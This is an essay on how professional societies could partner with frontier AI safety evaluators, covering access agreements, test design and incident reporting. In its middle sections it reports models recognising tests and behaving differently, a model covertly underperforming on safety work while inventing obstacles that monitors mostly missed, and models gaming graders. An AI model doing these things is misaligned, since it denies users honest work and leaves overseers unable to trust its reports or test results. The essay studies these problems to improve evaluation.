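A society that hires a testing laboratory could also work with the organisations that already test frontier models for dangers such as deception and cyberattack. These organisations are short of radiologists, lawyers and structural engineers, but they know many of the ways a test of an AI model can go wrong, and some of their staff now work in developers' offices.

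### Who does horizontal evaluation

| Evaluator | What it is | Can a developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of the British government | Yes, it tests by agreement |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Part of NIST, the US standards agency | Yes, it tests by agreement |
| METR, Apollo Research, Transluce | Private research organisations | Yes, unless they test a public model as ordinary customers |
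| External evaluators under the EU code | Whoever the developer appoints | The developer can choose among them, and sometimes needs none |
| European Commission's AI Office | The EU's regulator for general-purpose models | No |

Among the private groups, Apollo Research examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

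The AI Office has the strongest powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine the developer. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, the code requires independent external evaluators as well as the developer's own tests. A developer can go without external evaluators if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or that it searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

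The code names four risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public health. Bad medical advice to millions of people might qualify, but the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

### The access agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. A year earlier, developers had much more control over what these evaluators published. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy.

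Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that outsiders with deep access can publish reasoned conclusions about information that the company can't release. Anthropic gave METR that access in October. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), gives the terms in more detail.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. The table compares two of these agreements with Anthropic's METR agreement.

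| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts |
| Main limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or, usually, model architecture | Free discussion only with approved employees | OpenAI decides on each request for more |
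| What the company can keep out of print | Information in categories defined in advance; Anthropic decides what fits them | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluators can disclose about the limits | What access they really had | How redactions affect their conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused |

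Of the two other assessors, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire will examine what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include disclosure periods, so OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

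Critics think OpenAI's terms fall well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that its access is not "employee-like". On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

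Good access doesn't guarantee that readers see the evidence either. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For that report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October.

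A medical college could probably get better terms for publishing its own results. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers move faster, but the share of lung nodule questions that a model answers badly reveals little about how to build a model. A college could also ask the evaluators already based at Anthropic to check a few things for it, without placing its own people there.

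### When a model recognises a test

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the reasons testing a finished model isn't enough. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or it may do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says joint research with OpenAI showed that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave.

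A model that behaves more safely when it recognises a test could badly distort a society's results. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 3% of real consultations but in only 0.5% of the cases it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the society's cases and responds to the rest as it would in real consultations, the society would measure a rate of about 1%.

> measured rate = 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.0%

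The society would report a rate one-third of the true one. Writing a thousand more cases of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

Examination questions are easy to recognise, because few real messages begin with "A 58-year-old man presents with" and then give every relevant fact in order. A society could test whether recognising an evaluation changes a model's answers by giving it the same 300 cases twice, once unchanged and once with a sentence saying that the answers are for an evaluation. If the results differ, something besides the medical content is affecting the model's answers. If they don't, that is only mildly reassuring, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

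Embedded evaluators could look for more direct evidence in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers usually show the public a summary at most. OpenAI reports that access to the raw version let outside assessors identify sandbagging and scheming that they might otherwise have missed. An evaluator with that access could run 50 of a college's cases and count how often the model's reasoning mentions that it might be being tested. The count would miss any cases where the model recognised a test without mentioning it.

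Apollo's work with OpenAI found a related problem. As reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what a grader seemed to reward over what the user had asked for. A medical model with this tendency might learn that graders reward long, complete answers, then give such answers to busy doctors who wanted one line.

### When a model does worse work without saying so

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work without telling anyone. After staff saw the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was framed as research to make models more capable, and about 10% when it was framed as safety research.

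GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, which sometimes involved things like teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI concedes that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

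The experiment involved only coding, so it isn't evidence that Astra gives worse medical advice when it disapproves of a request. But many requests in medicine and law might raise ethical doubts, such as questions about assisted dying or a request for a defence brief for someone accused of a terrible crime. An open refusal is inconvenient, but it is much worse for a model to quietly write a weaker brief, because the lawyer then has no reason to look for another tool.

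A bar association could test for this with mirror-image cases. In one, a landlord asks for help evicting a tenant, and in the other the tenant asks for help staying. Lawyers design the facts so that both sides have equally good arguments, then grade the two briefs without knowing which the study is about. If the tenants' briefs are consistently better, the model may be holding back on the landlords'. (It may also simply have read more material written for tenants, so the association should try several kinds of dispute.)

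The test has to be fairly large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference as big as the one in OpenAI's study, assuming independent items, it needs:

> items per framing = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.84) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 490

The factor 7.84 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms. Detecting a fall from 90% to 84% takes the same number. OpenAI ran its comparison after staff noticed odd behaviour, and a society is unlikely to notice such behaviour by itself. Safety evaluators who see such a gap should therefore tell the societies whose members use the model.

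### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that ran Harvey's legal benchmark, also measures what models do when they don't know a fact. Its AA-Omniscience test covers several fields, including health and law. The firm takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates how often the model guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. The figures from October and November 2026 vary widely.

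| Model | Reasoning effort | Guessed when it didn't have the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 4% |

These rates cover only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 questions about drug doses correctly, so both would score 80 on an ordinary examination. On the other 20 questions, a model with a 59% rate would give about 12 wrong doses and decline to answer about eight times, while a model with a 4% rate would give about one wrong dose.

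A society can separate them by taking marks off for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points, a model gains by answering only if it is confident enough:

> answering pays when the chance of being right > k ÷ (1 + k)

With k = 3, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 75%. The two models would then score 80 − 36 = 44 and 80 − 3 = 77. The right penalty depends on the subject. A pharmacist might want at least 90% certainty about a child's dose, which means k = 9, while a wrong guess about the history of a building regulation does little harm.

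The published rates come from short factual questions, so they may not hold in a long consultation. A society can still use them to decide, with little effort, what to examine first. If a model guesses often, the society could add more cases in which the right answer is that nobody knows.

### What societies can supply

Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent of the company and to understand how tests of frontier models go wrong. Few medical colleges would have that understanding, but most safety evaluators couldn't tell whether a plan for treating sepsis is sound. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, made the general point that reviewers need expertise suited to the systems they assess, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

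Developers already hire specialists for their own safety tests. For two products in 2025, OpenAI asked biology experts to test their own scenarios on a model without the usual refusals. The experts rated how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert, and OpenAI used the ratings in deciding on release. A professional society could also supply such experts, but in these tests OpenAI chose the panel and wrote up the results.

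Societies have more to offer in four areas.

- Cases from practice, with the irrelevant details and missing facts left in. These make a test more realistic and also harder for the model to recognise.
- Graders whose qualifications someone has checked, with known rates of agreement.
- Definitions of serious harm. A safety evaluator can count wrong answers, but a college has to decide whether a delay of three months in a follow-up scan is a nuisance or a danger.
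- Incident reports. A doctor who spots a dangerous answer before it reaches the patient has no obvious place to send it.

The last may be the most valuable, because developers can't easily collect it themselves. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious damage to health. But OpenAI will rarely find out that a patient died after a doctor followed ChatGPT's advice. A society could collect reports in confidence, remove patients' details, and pass on the question, the answer, the model's version and the harm.

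Such reports can't give an error rate, since nobody knows how many similar questions the model answered well. They can still reveal failures that no one had thought to test for, and a society could turn each one into a new test case within days.

### From a shared form to a legal duty

Societies and safety evaluators could connect their work in several ways. The table runs from the loosest link to the tightest.

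| Link | How it would work | Closest existing example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reporting format | Everyone states the version, settings, number of cases, errors and limits on access in the same way | AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' working conditions | Similar forms can hide very different tests |
| Common test software | Societies write their tests for a program that safety evaluators already use | The UK institute's free software, Inspect | One bug can affect everybody's results |
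| Domain annex | A society writes or reviews one chapter of a model's safety report | SecureBio's reviews for Anthropic | The developer decides what material to share |
| Accredited domain laboratories | Societies set the standard and laboratories run the tests | ASME's system for boilers | Somebody has to pay the laboratories |
| Legal duty to give access | Developers must let recognised testers in | The AI Office's powers | It takes a new law, and laws change slowly |

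The first two could start now. Transluce will use AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum publishes, to record the conditions of its work at OpenAI. A radiology college could use AEF-1 for its own evaluation and add a line on who chose the cases. Inspect already runs a version of HealthBench, and any society that used Inspect could give its test to a safety institute to run alongside the institute's usual tests.

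A review by SecureBio, which works on biological threats, shows how a domain annex could work. According to 春夏冬, SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 added a very small but not negligible risk for known weapons, and a low but quite uncertain risk for new weapons. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review.

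Such a review can be useful even when the reviewer agrees with the developer. METR (2026) agreed with another chapter of the same report that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". A medical college could check a chapter on health advice in the same way, for example by asking how many of the developer's 5,000 test conversations involved children.

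Singapore has tried something closer to domain laboratories. In early 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and a government agency paired 17 organisations that used generative AI, some of them in healthcare and finance, with 16 testing companies. They tested finished applications rather than the underlying models. One lesson was that organisations shouldn't expect to have suitable test data ready. Professional societies could supply it. Singapore has since turned the pilot into a continuing programme, but participation is voluntary and the programme doesn't license anyone.

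In 2025, California's legislature considered SB 813, a bill that would have let the state license private organisations to certify AI models, but did not pass it that year. The original version would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. Unlike badge schemes for general chatbots, this would have given developers a reason to apply, but it would also have encouraged them to look for the most lenient certifier.

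Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that would let evaluators work without a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Anthropic also aims to have a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic would prefer government or pooled funding. Neither exists for this purpose, so the company directly pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture.

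The AI Office's power to demand access belongs to the Commission and the experts it appoints. A European medical college does not have this power, although the Commission could in principle appoint the college's members as experts.

### How one release might go

Suppose a developer plans to launch a new model in eight weeks. A radiology college has written the test cases, and an accredited laboratory runs them.

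1. The developer gives the same numbered build to a safety evaluator and to the laboratory, with an agreement to delete the questions afterwards.
2. The safety evaluator reads the model's reasoning on 50 sample cases. It finds that the model suspects a test in 20 of those written like examination questions but in only two of those copied from real messages. The laboratory therefore rewrites the first kind.
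3. The evaluator also warns that the model often guesses. The college adds cases in which the scan can't settle the diagnosis.
4. The laboratory runs 300 cases, and specialists find two serious errors. Both times the model gave the standard follow-up schedule to a patient with a known cancer. With two errors in 300 cases, the true rate could be as high as 2.1%, so the model misses the college's limit of 1%.
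5. The developer adds an instruction that makes the model ask about earlier cancers. The college treats this as a new version. It allows one more attempt, with 300 new cases, and finds no serious errors.
6. On launch day, the developer publishes its safety report with a two-page annex by the college. The annex gives both results, the exact version and settings, and the topics that the college didn't test. The college has the final word on the text, apart from redactions in categories agreed in advance.
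7. The laboratory types 50 of the cases into the public chatbot to check that members get similar answers.
8. Five weeks later, three radiologists report that the chatbot has stopped asking about earlier cancers. The laboratory confirms it and finds that the developer has shortened the hidden instructions. The college suspends that part of the annex the same day and tells the developer and the safety evaluator, who may want to know what else changed.

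Most of these steps need only a contract and some cooperation. Step 8 is the most likely to fail because it depends on busy radiologists filling in a form. The college could make that easier by adding a button to the reporting software radiologists already use.

### Delay, duplication and false assurance

Developers would reasonably object to waiting. SecureBio's review took two months, and a developer that had to wait for 20 professions would be ready to replace the model before the last review finished. Delay can also hurt patients. If a new model makes half as many serious errors as the current one, doctors have to use the worse model for longer. It therefore makes sense to run the domain tests in parallel with the safety tests and publish whatever is ready at launch. A missing annex shouldn't block the release, but a serious finding might justify disabling one use, such as advice on children's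 doses.

Duplicated work is an easier problem to solve. Twenty societies don't each need to measure how often a model guesses or detects that it is being tested, and they can share software and access agreements. Some repetition is useful, though, because a second review can change the assessment. Anthropic and METR looked at much of the same evidence about automated research, and both concluded that catastrophic risk was low, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two rival studies of OpenEvidence are another example.

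Some experts worry about false assurance. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing and verification because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught their models to game those tests.

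METR's October review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report supports her. According to 春夏冬, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or training. It also doubted that the report's methods would have reliably detected a high risk.

An annex from a respected medical college could make this worse. Readers might take "no serious errors in 300 radiology cases" as a sign that the whole model is safe, but the test doesn't measure whether an agent built on the model would delete a hospital's files. The college's result also depends on the model behaving the same way outside the test. If the safety evaluators can't confirm that it does, the college should state this next to the score, not in a footnote.

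Cotra's argument applies less to the domain tests. Radiologists have settled ways to decide whether a follow-up interval was right. They can compare it with a guideline or see what happened to the patient. Delaying the domain tests until the science of scheming is mature would be a mistake.

### Risks that belong to no profession

Dividing the work between professions and safety institutes could leave gaps. For example, a man might tell a chatbot that he has lost his job, can't pay his rent and has stopped sleeping. A bar association would test the advice about eviction, and a psychiatric association would test the reply about sleep. Neither would check whether the chatbot detected that the two problems together made him a suicide risk. Safety institutes look mainly for much larger dangers, so they might not test for this either.

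Other uses have no professional society to evaluate them. People ask chatbots about caring for an elderly parent, or talk to them every evening because they are lonely. Some professions have a society that is too small to pay for a test. If developers could cite annexes from medicine, law and engineering, they might feel less pressure to evaluate the uses that no annex covers.

The gap already exists. A few domain tests could make it more visible if somebody kept a public list of what people use the models for and who has tested each use. Developers could supply the uses from their logs, as counts by topic with no conversations attached. A safety institute could maintain the list and spend part of its budget on testing the most common untested uses. It could ask nurses, social workers and debt advisers to write the cases together, so that a single case covers all the problems of the man with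 the unpaid rent.
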